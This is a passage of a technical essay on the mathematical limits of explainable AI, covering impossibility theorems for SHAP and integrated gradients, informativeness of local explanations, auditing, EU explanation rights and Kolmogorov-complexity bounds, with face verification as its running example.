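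With only the nose visible, the true score is 0 and the error is |n|. With only the two eyes visible, the error is |l + r|, and with all three parts it is |2 − l − n − r|. These three errors add up to at least 2, whatever the attributions. The best choice gives the nose 1 and the eyes 0, which wrongly suggests that the eyes never matter. Giving one point to the group "left eye and nose" and one to "nose and right eye" removes every error.

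You et al. call such features correlated, but their theorem concerns features that act together in the function, not measurements that rise and fall together across people. They calculate that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. Some of this growth is inevitable, because the total covers every set of visible features and each new feature doubles the number of sets. They also prove that m groups are enough to remove the error for a polynomial with m terms, though m may be enormous for a deep network.

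The method of You et al., also called Sum-of-Parts, converts an existing classifier into one whose score is a weighted sum. A trained module selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the picture's patches. The original network classifies the picture once for each group, with everything else hidden, and another module sets the weight of each answer in the sum. To check that the choice of patches did not give away the answer, You et al. trained a separate network to guess the class from the outlines of the groups, and it did no better than chance.

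On a set of ImageNet pictures, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for BagNet and 9.7% for the original network. Converting the network therefore nearly tripled its errors. RRFNet had no such increase in errors on faces. Engineers trained it from the start to work with patches, and alignment may make faces unusually easy, because it puts the eyes and mouth in roughly the same squares every time.

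## Proofs about what the explanation of one decision can tell, from 2022

A proof can show that no explanation method with a certain property will succeed, even one not yet invented. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved such a result for a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. They asked whether an attribution lets its user work out how the model would respond to a change in one feature. The traveller at the gate might similarly ask whether a slightly narrower mouth would have raised or lowered the similarity.

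### Equal attributions for opposite behaviour

The proof requires an attribution method to be complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output for the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone. Both properties sound desirable, and they are part of why many people trust SHAP and integrated gradients more than plain gradients.

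A single feature is enough to show the problem. By completeness, its attribution must equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In this example, the baseline is 0, the input is 1 and there are three possible models.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution | Slope at 1 | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B: 2.5x up to x = 0.8, then 6 − 5x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.5 |
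| C: 3 − 3x up to x = 0.75, then x | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1.1 |

Model B peaks at 2 when x = 0.8 and is falling at the input. It gets the same attribution as A, although raising x there increases A's output and reduces B's. Integrated gradients cannot distinguish them either, because B's average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Models A and C are identical from x = 0.75 upwards, yet their attributions have opposite signs because the models differ at the distant baseline.

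For models with many features, the theorem assumes a fairly rich class of possible models. The class must contain functions that behave near the input in whatever way the user wants to test and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately large networks of the usual kind meet this condition because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces. The proof constructs models whose output near the input depends only on the feature in question. Changing the slopes of the straight pieces farther away can then give that feature any attribution.

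Suppose a user sees an attribution of 1 and answers "the output will fall" with probability τ. The answer is right with probability 1 − τ for model A and τ for model B. These add up to 1 whatever τ is, so the user might as well toss a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attributions of a complete and linear method guarantees a better total over all models in the class.

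A study of clinical trials concluded that certain conditions for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results because their Shapley values were near zero. That does not follow, because an attribution can be zero where the output is changing. For example, a function that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1 has an attribution of zero at x = 1, although its output is falling steeply there.

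The theorem does not apply to the gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient is 1 for model A and −5 for model B, so it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough step. For this task, the gradient is more reliable than the two methods designed to satisfy axioms, even though it is the simplest of the three.

Model B may look contrived, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often an attribution has the wrong sign for a family of ordinary curves. Take the functions ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.5. The slope, 2a − 1, is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution, 0.5a − 1, is positive only when a is above 2. The signs therefore disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens 29% of the time. In the general version, which allows higher powers of x, they disagree between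 a quarter and half of the time.

### Trained networks on eight data sets

Training might still produce only networks for which attributions work. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. Five of the data sets were tables, on subjects such as credit applications and the origin of wines, and three were collections of small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

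For 20 examples from each data set, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. From these recordings they determined whether the output was higher on average after an increase in the feature than after a decrease, and whether it varied unusually strongly with the feature. They then tried to answer the same two questions from the attributions alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tables but not others. On the images, all five methods were about as good as guessing. Integrated gradients usually did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, and a user would have no way to know this beforehand.

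These networks had learned real tasks, so the problem the theorem describes is not limited to contrived functions. But the image results are less relevant to heat maps than they look, because the features were single pixels, ten per test, and people read a heat map by regions. A single pixel hardly affects the output of most image classifiers, so the direction of its effect is hard to predict and unimportant. The test would be more useful for face verification if its features were regions such as the eyes or the mouth.

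### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on suitable inputs. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L per unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more. A test on n random values in that range never reports an effect where there is none, and it detects a real one with probability

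1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the term in brackets is 0.6, so five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The same limit on L would not help SHAP or integrated gradients, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models that satisfy that limit.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. With the same numbers and a detection rate of 90%, a user needs about 20,000 runs to check whether a ten-pixel watermark can affect the output. Nobody could search the 37,632 values of an aligned face photograph this way. But an examiner testing one particular edit, such as a mouth three pixels narrower, needs only one run.

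### Ruling something out

The theorem leaves open what users can learn from gradients, and it does not cover explanations that consist of rules or altered inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these together. The first version appeared in August 2025 under a different title, and a thoroughly revised version followed on 30 November 2026. The paper starts from the conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if the model is already simple.

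To prove a version of this, they had to define "useful". They required only that an explanation rule out some behaviour that the prediction alone does not. The definition has four steps.

1. The user starts with a function class F, the set of models that are possible given what the user already knows. Examples are all decision trees with at most three levels of questions, or all differentiable functions.
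2. The user learns the output at an input x₀. This leaves the functions in F that give this output at x₀.
3. The user receives the explanation. This leaves only the functions that also fit the explanation.
4. Someone draws a random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, the functions left after step 3 can produce fewer combinations of outputs on the sample than those left after step 2.

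An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "The system rejected the pair because the similarity was below the threshold" is true, but it only repeats the decision. An explanation can also rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree gives a constant output within each box, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at x₀ rules out only the trees with a boundary through x₀, and the remaining trees can still behave in every other way that was possible before.

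The first version measured the last step differently, by Rademacher complexity, which expresses how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Give each of n random inputs a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the function in the class that makes

(σ₁f(x₁) + σ₂f(x₂) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) / n

as large as possible, and average the result over many samples and coin tosses. An explanation counted as informative if it lowered this average.

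The two definitions can give different results. Suppose the user knows that a model gives the same output everywhere except at x₀, and that this output is −1, 0 or 1. An explanation that excludes 0 leaves two possibilities instead of three, so it is informative under the revised definition. But a function with an output of −1 or 1 always fits random labels at least as well as one with an output of 0, so excluding 0 doesn't change the Rademacher complexity, and the explanation is uninformative under the first definition. Günther and colleagues show that every explanation that is informative under the first definition is also informative under the revised one. It is therefore harder to show that an explanation is uninformative under the revised definition, which makes the negative results stronger.

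### What a gradient leaves open

Suppose all the user knows about a model f is that it is differentiable, and the explanation is the gradient at x₀. Now consider

g(x) = f(x) + c‖x − x₀‖²

where ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance from x₀. The added term is zero at x₀, and so is its slope, so f and g have the same output and the same gradient there. At a distance of 0.1 they differ by 0.01c. With c = 50 the difference is 0.5, and a suitable c gives g any output one likes at any one other input.

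The full proof covers many other inputs at once and works in the opposite direction. It starts with any differentiable function that has the right output at x₀, whatever its outputs at the sampled inputs. It then bends the function to have the required gradient at x₀, but only inside a ball around x₀ too small to contain any sampled input. The outputs at the sampled inputs stay the same, so the gradient rules out none of them. Limiting the slope does not help, because the slope can still change arbitrarily abruptly.

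A model can even be simple at large scale and still have useless gradients. The function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from the straight line x by more than 0.001, but its slope at x = 0 is 11. Günther and colleagues proved in the first version that gradients are uninformative for functions that may contain such ripples.

A limit on curvature, meaning on how fast the gradient can change, lets the gradient narrow the range of possible similarities. Suppose a verifier rejects a pair with a similarity of 0.76 because the threshold is 0.80. The gradient predicts that a certain change to the photograph raises the similarity by 0.6 per unit of distance, and the slope never exceeds 1 in either direction. Without the limit on curvature, the similarity at a distance of 0.1 could be anything from 0.66 to 0.86.

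| Largest curvature | Possible similarity at distance 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (a straight line) | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.67 to 0.86 |

If the curvature is at most 2, the gradient fixes the output to within 0.01, and the altered pair must match. If the curvature may be as high as 20, the gradient no longer determines whether the pair matches. It still counts as informative under the definition in all four rows, because even with a curvature of 200 it fixes the output to within 0.0001 at a distance of 0.001. The definition therefore requires very little, and Günther and colleagues called measuring the amount of information the obvious next step.

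### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP's failure is less obvious, because its values depend on the model's behaviour far from x₀. With ten features, however, a SHAP explanation is only ten numbers, which Lundberg and Lee's formula computes from 1,023 unknown averages. Except for the average over all inputs, these averages involve only inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. A new input with continuous features practically never does. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore give new inputs any outputs, in boxes so small that they do not affect the SHAP values.

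The first version extends this to sums of one function per feature, the models for which SHAP is exact. SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution at x₀, but if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree, that contribution does not restrict what the feature contributes at any other value. Face verifiers that add up the contributions of patches have the same limitation. The contribution of the left eye in one pair of photographs is exact, but the eye will not look exactly the same in a new photograph. To say anything about the contribution of similar eyes, one also has to know how quickly the output of that patch's network can change with its input.

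Another example in the first version has two features that are equal in all real data. SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, so the model's maker can choose the outputs for these combinations to produce the required SHAP values without changing any real decision. Slack and colleagues had earlier exploited SHAP's use of unrealistic inputs to hide a classifier's reliance on race.

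Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed two years after LIME, explain a decision with a rule such as "the output is the same whenever feature 1 is above 3 and feature 2 is between 5 and 8". The rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same answer from the model. A rule with a precision of 1 is informative for any class of models, because it gives the model's answer for a whole region. A precision of 0.95 makes the rule uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, since all the sampled inputs could be among the 5% that get a different answer.

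What a counterfactual explanation tells the user depends on what the provider guarantees. If the provider guarantees only that the verifier would accept the altered photograph, the user learns the verifier's answer for one more input. If the provider also guarantees that it is the nearest such photograph, the user learns that the verifier rejects everything closer to the original. An explanation with this second guarantee is informative even for very rich classes, but the search programs used in practice are not guaranteed to find the nearest change.

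| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | Functions with limited slopes and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different answer | Differentiable functions, trees of any depth | Functions with limited slopes, trees of limited depth |
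| Nearest input with a different answer | | Differentiable functions, trees of any depth |

Günther and colleagues derive two remedies from these results. The provider can disclose a property of the model, such as a limit on its curvature or the depth of a tree, which shrinks the function class before the user sees any explanation. Or the provider can leave the rest of the model unspecified and guarantee the explanation over a region. For a gradient, the provider would state a radius r and a number δ, and guarantee that within distance r the gradient changes by at most δ per unit. With r = 0.1 and δ = 2, the user gets the second row of the similarity table without knowing anything about the model's curvature elsewhere. Both remedies depend on someone being able to check what the provider claims.

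### Possible and probable behaviour

The definition counts every outcome that remains possible, however unlikely, which makes it a strict test for the anchor with a precision of 0.95. If 95% of the photographs that satisfy a rule lead to a rejection, a traveller whose next photograph satisfies it should expect another rejection, and most people would say that the traveller has learned something. SHAP values also reveal the model's average output, because they add up to the difference between the output and that average, but knowing the average does not rule out any outputs on a finite sample.

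By the same standard, a million correct decisions in a test would give no information about the next decision of an unrestricted model. Engineers are still right to rely on such tests, because they care about how often a verifier fails, and a random sample is good evidence of that. The negative theorems show that an explanation offers no guarantee unless the user knows something about the model, but they do not rule out that explanations are useful as statistical evidence. A guarantee matters most when the provider has chosen the model and has an interest in the outcome, as when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant.

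The negative results also hold when users pool their explanations. The definition considers one explanation at a time, but Günther and colleagues extend the results to any finite number of explanations. Pooling might still help greatly with restricted models, where each explanation rules something out.

Whether an explanation is informative also depends on who receives it. An engineer who has all the weights of a network already knows the exact function, so in the formal sense the engineer can't learn anything new from an explanation. In practice, the engineer may still learn a lot from a heat map that highlights a camera's watermark, because nobody can see this by reading millions of weights. The definition covers only what follows logically from an explanation, not the work it can save. It is a better fit for the traveller, who sees only the decision and whatever the operator chooses to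 add.

### From tables to face photographs

The first version presented its results as valid for any numerical inputs, including images. The revision covers only tables and leaves images to future work. The argument about gradients also applies to images, because it does not depend on what the numbers mean. If a verifier's similarity function is known only to be differentiable, its gradient at one photograph does not determine the similarity of any other photograph. The proof for SHAP is harder to apply to images, because it relies on new inputs sharing no exact value with the original. Digital photographs usually have only 256 brightness levels, so two photographs nearly always have identical values at some pixels.

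The positive results also carry over, but they may have little practical value when distance is measured in pixels. With a curvature limit of 2, the gradient is guaranteed to predict the similarity to within 0.01 only up to a distance of 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 37,632 values of an aligned photograph, alters each value by about an eighth of one brightness level, which is too little for a camera to record. Replacing the eyes with a stranger's can easily move a photograph by a distance of 6.9. For the same guarantee to hold at that distance, the curvature would have to stay below about 0.0004.

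It makes more sense to choose variables that people ask about, such as the width of the mouth. An examiner can widen the mouth in a photograph step by step and plot the similarity against its width. If the curve is nearly straight over the range of widths found in real mouths, a single slope describes it well, however the network responds to other changes in the pixels. The examiner has then found a simple function inside a complicated one, but had to run the network many times, and the curve may look different for the next traveller.

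Trained networks are not arbitrary differentiable functions. Training starts from small random weights, changes them gradually and stops at a network that works on millions of photographs, which may well favour smooth functions. If researchers could prove that every network from a certain training procedure has low curvature, those networks' gradients would give useful information, but no such proof exists for face verifiers.

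The evidence suggests that the gradient of an ordinary image network can change quickly. Ghorbani and colleagues moved a heat map from a lorry to a cloud with changes to the image that were too small to see, which would be impossible if the gradient changed slowly. Bilodeau and colleagues computed attributions for their image networks that were no better than guesses. Networks trained to have low curvature look more promising, and Günther and colleagues cite research in which such image classifiers reached high accuracy. A border agency could ask its supplier for such a network and for the limits it satisfies, but it would still have to find out whether these limits are tight enough to cover a change in expression or a new pair of glasses.

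### Checking the explanations from outside

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied whether outsiders could detect made-up explanations. The auditor might be a regulator, or a group of customers who pool what they have received. It sees the model's decisions and explanations for a random sample of inputs, but cannot choose inputs to run the model on.

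Each explanation in their framework consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to agree with the model there. Anchors have this form, and gradients and LIME have it implicitly. SHAP does not, so the results do not cover it. To check an explanation, the auditor counts how often the simple classifier disagrees with the model on the other inputs in the region. The auditor uses these counts to estimate what share of all explanations have too many disagreements.

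Small regions are hard to audit because they contain hardly any other inputs. If a random input falls into a region with probability λ, the auditor needs on average 1/λ inputs to see one in that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that combining weak evidence from many regions does not, in general, avoid this problem. The amount of data needed for a reliable audit grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and they describe an auditing procedure that succeeds with about that much.

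They show how small λ can get with inputs that lie on three nested spheres of slightly different sizes. The model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If a linear explanation for an input on the outer sphere is meant to hold within a ball around that input, then either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 20, this fraction is less than one in a billion. The model is simple to describe, but its boundary curves away from any flat approximation, and in high dimensions almost all other inputs lie outside the region where the approximation holds.

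Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure λ for photographs, but they expect it to be extremely small, because the linear formula behind one image's heat map would classify almost no other natural image correctly. If they are right, a group of rejected travellers could never collect enough photographs to find out whether the gate's explanations were invented. Passing the audit would not be enough for trust either, because an explanation can agree with the model in its region and still mislead.

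Auditing is much easier if the auditor can choose the inputs. About 740 runs on random inputs from one explanation's region are enough to estimate its share of disagreements to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however small the region is. For faces, the auditor would need a program that generates realistic variations of a photograph. The runs could also reveal that a promised limit on curvature in the region is false, but they could not prove that it holds, because it must hold at every point and the runs test only some of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can establish trust, and they leave open what kind of access is needed.

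### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but this may not include the traveller at the gate. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems and seriously affect a person. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the original timetable, the right applied from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the amended Act keeps the right, although the amendments may have changed the date. The Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, exempts biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so one-to-one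 face verification is probably not covered. According to a legal comment from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 matters only where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't already give such a right. The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. The GDPR's right concerns fully automated decisions, so it may not apply if an officer decides about every traveller whom the gate rejects. Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can achieve the transparency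 such laws aim for. The kind of statement the court suggested is a counterfactual, which can be true and easy to check but still reveal almost nothing about the model's other decisions.

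## Whether a complex model can have a short and faithful explanation

The proofs about single decisions concern how much an explanation rules out. Many people have a simpler worry, that a network of millions of numbers may be too complicated to have a true explanation that a person could read.

### The comparison with physics

On the forum LessWrong, *a parable of explainability* compares machine learning with physics. Most people can't understand physics, and judging whether a borrower will repay may be just as complicated. Perhaps we notice the complexity of physics only because physicists have been collecting data for so much longer. Nothing guarantees that people can understand how the world works, so a good credit model may have no simple explanation. Most people trust physics anyway because scanners and graphics cards work, and a border agency might want to trust its face verifier for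 the same kind of reason.

But outsiders can check a few of the claims of physics themselves, and each one that holds up gives them more reason to trust the rest. Physicists can also answer further questions and teach others, whereas nobody can yet tell the traveller why a deep network rejected the match. Physics is also compact. A few pages can describe the Higgs boson, although the experiments that found it produced an enormous amount of data.

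Physics therefore has short, faithful explanations that most people cannot use. This problem differs from having no short explanation, and from having one that would take too long to find. Faster computers might solve the last problem, but they would not help with the other two.

Some sceptics add that effort should go into accuracy rather than explanations, since people may reject a good model because its reasons look wrong. Suppose a verifier is slightly more accurate when it relies on ears rather than eyes, and border guards distrust it for that. The best reply is that the verifier has a good explanation, which the guards dislike. From that explanation, the guards might also learn that ears helped only because of a quirk in the photographs, like the snow behind the wolves.

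Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that explanations may never catch up with models. People can absorb only so much, so an explanation has to leave out more as the model grows. Sarkar finds this less troubling than it sounds, because a model can be useful without a correct explanation. For centuries astronomers predicted the planets' movements accurately using a satisfying but wrong explanation, in which the planets moved around the Earth on epicycles, circles that move on other circles.

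Epicycles predicted well where a planet would appear, but they would have been a poor guide to sending a spacecraft there. Similarly, a face verifier with a wrong explanation may serve its operator well but mislead a traveller who wants to know what to change.

An explanation can leave out details without being worse for it. In another of Sarkar's examples, an employee is late because the bus was cancelled. The explanation doesn't need to include anything about the employee's neurons, because the question was why the employee was late rather than on time.

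### Can anyone undo a network's steps?

In *New Research Vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn*, published in Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba reaches the much stronger conclusion that nobody can ever explain a neural network. For Saba, explaining means working back from an answer to its parts, and he argues that a network loses the parts when it combines them. For example, if a unit with two inputs outputs 0.87, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have produced that value, so one cannot tell from the output alone which of them occurred.

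Many different inputs can give a network the same output, but an explanation doesn't have to start from the output alone. The weights of a finished network stay the same, and a computer can store every intermediate value while the network runs. If the record shows weights of 0.5 and 0.9 and inputs of 1.2 and 0.3, we can calculate directly that the unit added 0.60 and 0.27. The old weighted sum is no easier to invert, since infinitely many combinations of eye, nose and mouth differences give a score of 1.25, but its table still explains why the system refused pair A.

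Saba's better point is that the record shows one input contributed 0.60, but not what that input stands for. Sarkar similarly observes that engineers can replay any decision and inspect it in full, yet still have to summarise what they find. Saba takes the argument from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who held in 1988 that networks cannot build thoughts systematically out of reusable parts. Saba adds that nobody has convincingly answered them. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) offers a partial answer. It distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought" and argues that the supposed conflict with neural networks disappears, though a harder form of the challenge remains unmet.

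### The shortest program

A complete record of a decision is faithful but very long. To prove anything about shorter explanations, researchers need a measure of length that doesn't depend on wording. Several use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the string 01 repeated a million times. It has two million characters, but a program of fewer than 70 characters prints it. For a sequence of two million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by that much.

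The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. Using a different programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. No general procedure can calculate it, and the number of weights gives only an upper limit. Sarkar mentions the hypothesis that a large network usually contains a much smaller one that would perform as well if trained on its own.

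### Explanations simpler than the model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. Writing K for Kolmogorov complexity and c for a constant, Rao proves that

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

The proof is that if an explanation g agreed with the model f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g. Rudin had made much the same point without the mathematics.

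By the theorem, an explanation far simpler than the model must be wrong on some input, but such errors can be very rare. Suppose a verifier follows the rule with three measurements, except that it always accepts one particular image whose 37,632 pixel values came from a random number generator. Describing the exception takes about 301,000 bits, while describing the rule takes only a few hundred. The rule alone is therefore a far simpler explanation, and it is wrong only about the random image, which no camera will ever take.

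Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The theorem above is not enough to show this, because an error on one input in a billion is negligible for most purposes.

A local explanation only has to match the model near a single photograph. Any explanation of the whole model can also be used there, so for a given length, the maximum error of the best local explanation can't be larger than that of the best global one, and it may be much smaller. In the example, the rule with three measurements describes the verifier perfectly near an ordinary photograph.

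Another theorem of Rao's is meant to show how short local explanations can be. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, the explanation "the output stays as it is" is accurate to within δ up to a distance of δ/L, and stating the output takes only a few bits. This explanation is short because it contains almost no information about the model. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, its accuracy is guaranteed only up to a distance of 0.01. A change of that size, spread evenly over an aligned face photograph, alters each pixel value by about a hundredth of one brightness level.

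For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into small pieces and gives each piece its own constant output. The length given in the proof includes the program that looks up the right piece but not the list of constants, so it holds only for small neighbourhoods. The list can be huge, since doubling the radius in 20 dimensions multiplies the region's volume by about a million.

The same method can describe a whole model, but the number of grid cells it needs grows very quickly with the number of features. With L = 1, features between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.05, three features need 5,832 cells and 20 features need about 10³³. These figures are upper limits. Some models need far less, such as a weighted sum of 20 features, which fits on one line. Rao also states a lower limit for every function whose slope is at most L, but a constant function is a counterexample.

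### Performance, complexity and length

Suzuki and Wang connect the length of an explanation with how well the model performs. Their result covers models that give each possible output y a probability Q(y | x) for an input x, as language models and image generators do. The log perplexity of an output is −log₂ Q(y | x), which is 0 bits if the model was certain of it and 3 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8. Let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. Then

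−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a fixed negative number that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. Averaging over inputs and correct outputs gives the main theorem: expected log perplexity plus the expected length of a completely faithful explanation cannot fall much below the expected complexity of the output given the input.

The proof builds a program out of the explanation. By definition, a completely faithful explanation lets a computer calculate the probability of every output as precisely as desired. A standard coding method then assigns each output a code word of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits, so likelier outputs get shorter code words. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form a program that turns x into y, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x).

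Suppose a prompt asks for the text of a novel, and the shortest program that prints the novel is a million bits long. A model that recites the novel with certainty has a log perplexity of 0, so a completely faithful explanation of its output must in effect contain the novel, which takes about a million bits, or 143,000 characters at 7 bits each.

A long output can have a short explanation. If a model produces a million random coin tosses, the output's complexity and log perplexity are both about a million bits, but "every sequence is equally likely" is a complete explanation. The inequality implies a long explanation only when the model predicts an output well and no short program could have produced that output.

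Suzuki and Wang foresee the objection that log perplexity might always cancel the complexity. They prove that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large, using a single fixed string much like the novel. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is for ordinary text or photographs, and nobody can calculate the complexity to find out. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program can do what large language models do, and point out that text generators performed poorly before such models existed. This is a reasonable guess, at least for a model that has to store many unrelated facts.

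They conclude that a model cannot perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful. For most applications, they would give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter. Their theorem does not cover explanations that are right to within 1%, which might be far shorter.

### A yes-or-no answer

For face verification, the inequality barely constrains the length of an explanation. The output is "match" or "no match", and a tiny program can print either, so C(y | x) is never more than a small constant. The negative number c probably cancels that constant, in which case an explanation of length zero would satisfy the inequality for every pair of photographs.

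"The verifier rejects this pair with certainty" is a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, because a computer can read the probability of each answer from it. But it only repeats the decision, so it isn't informative by Günther and colleagues' definition.

Suzuki and Wang note that the inequality also covers a model's internal values if they are added to its output. Two embeddings of 512 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, have 16,384 bits. The most the inequality could then require is about 2,300 characters, roughly a page, and a page of coded embedding values would satisfy it.

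We learn more about the whole verifier if we treat its answers for a million pairs as one output. Suppose a verifier is right 99.7% of the time and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.997. Its log perplexity for the correct answers is about 30,000 bits in total. A faithful explanation has to supply nearly all the rest of the information needed to get from the photographs to the correct answers, which may be very little or several hundred thousand bits. If a short rule could tell people apart, the explanation could be short too. Engineers have looked for such a rule since Bledsoe's time, but measured distances between facial features never came close to the accuracy of deep networks. These failed attempts make a short rule unlikely, but they don't prove that none exists.

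### The cost of finding an explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Researchers have studied this problem for a kind of explanation called a sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees a decision whatever values the other features take. In the verifier with three measurements, the eyes alone are a sufficient reason for refusing pair A, because their contribution is above the threshold and the other contributions cannot be negative. A sufficient reason for the decision on pair B must include all three features.

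For a weighted sum, sorting the contributions is enough to find the smallest sufficient reason. Finding it is harder for other models. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) proposed to call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions take less computation to answer. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees. So no method can be fast on every tree unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), which most computer scientists doubt.

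Neural networks are harder still, because a program has to search through the possible sets of features and, for each set, check that no combination of the other features would change the decision. These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to explain.

Bassan and colleagues also studied a looser version, in which fixing the features has to preserve the decision only with a certain probability. They look for a set from which no more features can be removed. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a program can quickly find such a set for the model as a whole, even if the model is a neural network, but finding one for a single decision remains NP-hard.

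For example, suppose a verifier accepts everyone except people who wear glasses in poor light, and all four combinations of glasses and lighting are equally common. The single decision in the table is to accept a person with glasses in good light.

| What is fixed | Chance that this decision stays the same | Average over all four decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 62.5% |
| Glasses | 50% | 75% |
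| Lighting | 100% | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, fixing more features never lowers the figure. A program can start with all the features fixed and try releasing them one by one. If releasing a feature takes the figure below the required level, releasing it later would too, so the program needs to try each feature only once. In the middle column, fixing more features can lower the figure. If the required level is 70%, releasing the lighting while keeping the glasses fixed fails at 50%, but releasing both succeeds at 75%. With many features, a program may have to try a vast number of combinations.

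A local explanation can be shorter than a global one, as Rao's argument shows, but much harder to find. Finding the parts of a network that carry out a task is similarly hard.

Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* discusses computational irreducibility, the idea that predicting a system's behaviour may take as much work as running the system, even with complete information about it. That much work is manageable for one altered photograph, but it matters for questions about a whole category, such as every possible photograph of the traveller wearing glasses.

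### Short explanations that nobody can use

*Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, considers what would happen if P = NP and someone had a fast algorithm for NP problems. The algorithm could find the smallest circuit for a task such as planning a salesman's shortest route, but nobody would know why the circuit worked. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams replied that the algorithm could also find the shortest proof that the circuit was correct, though people might not understand the proof.

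A very short description can be just as unhelpful. If a network learned a board game only by playing against itself, its training program, the rules and one random seed are enough to reproduce every weight exactly. Together they form a complete and faithful description of the network in perhaps a few thousand lines, but a player who read them would not learn why the network made a certain move. A face verifier doesn't even have a short description of this kind, because the description would have to include its training photographs.

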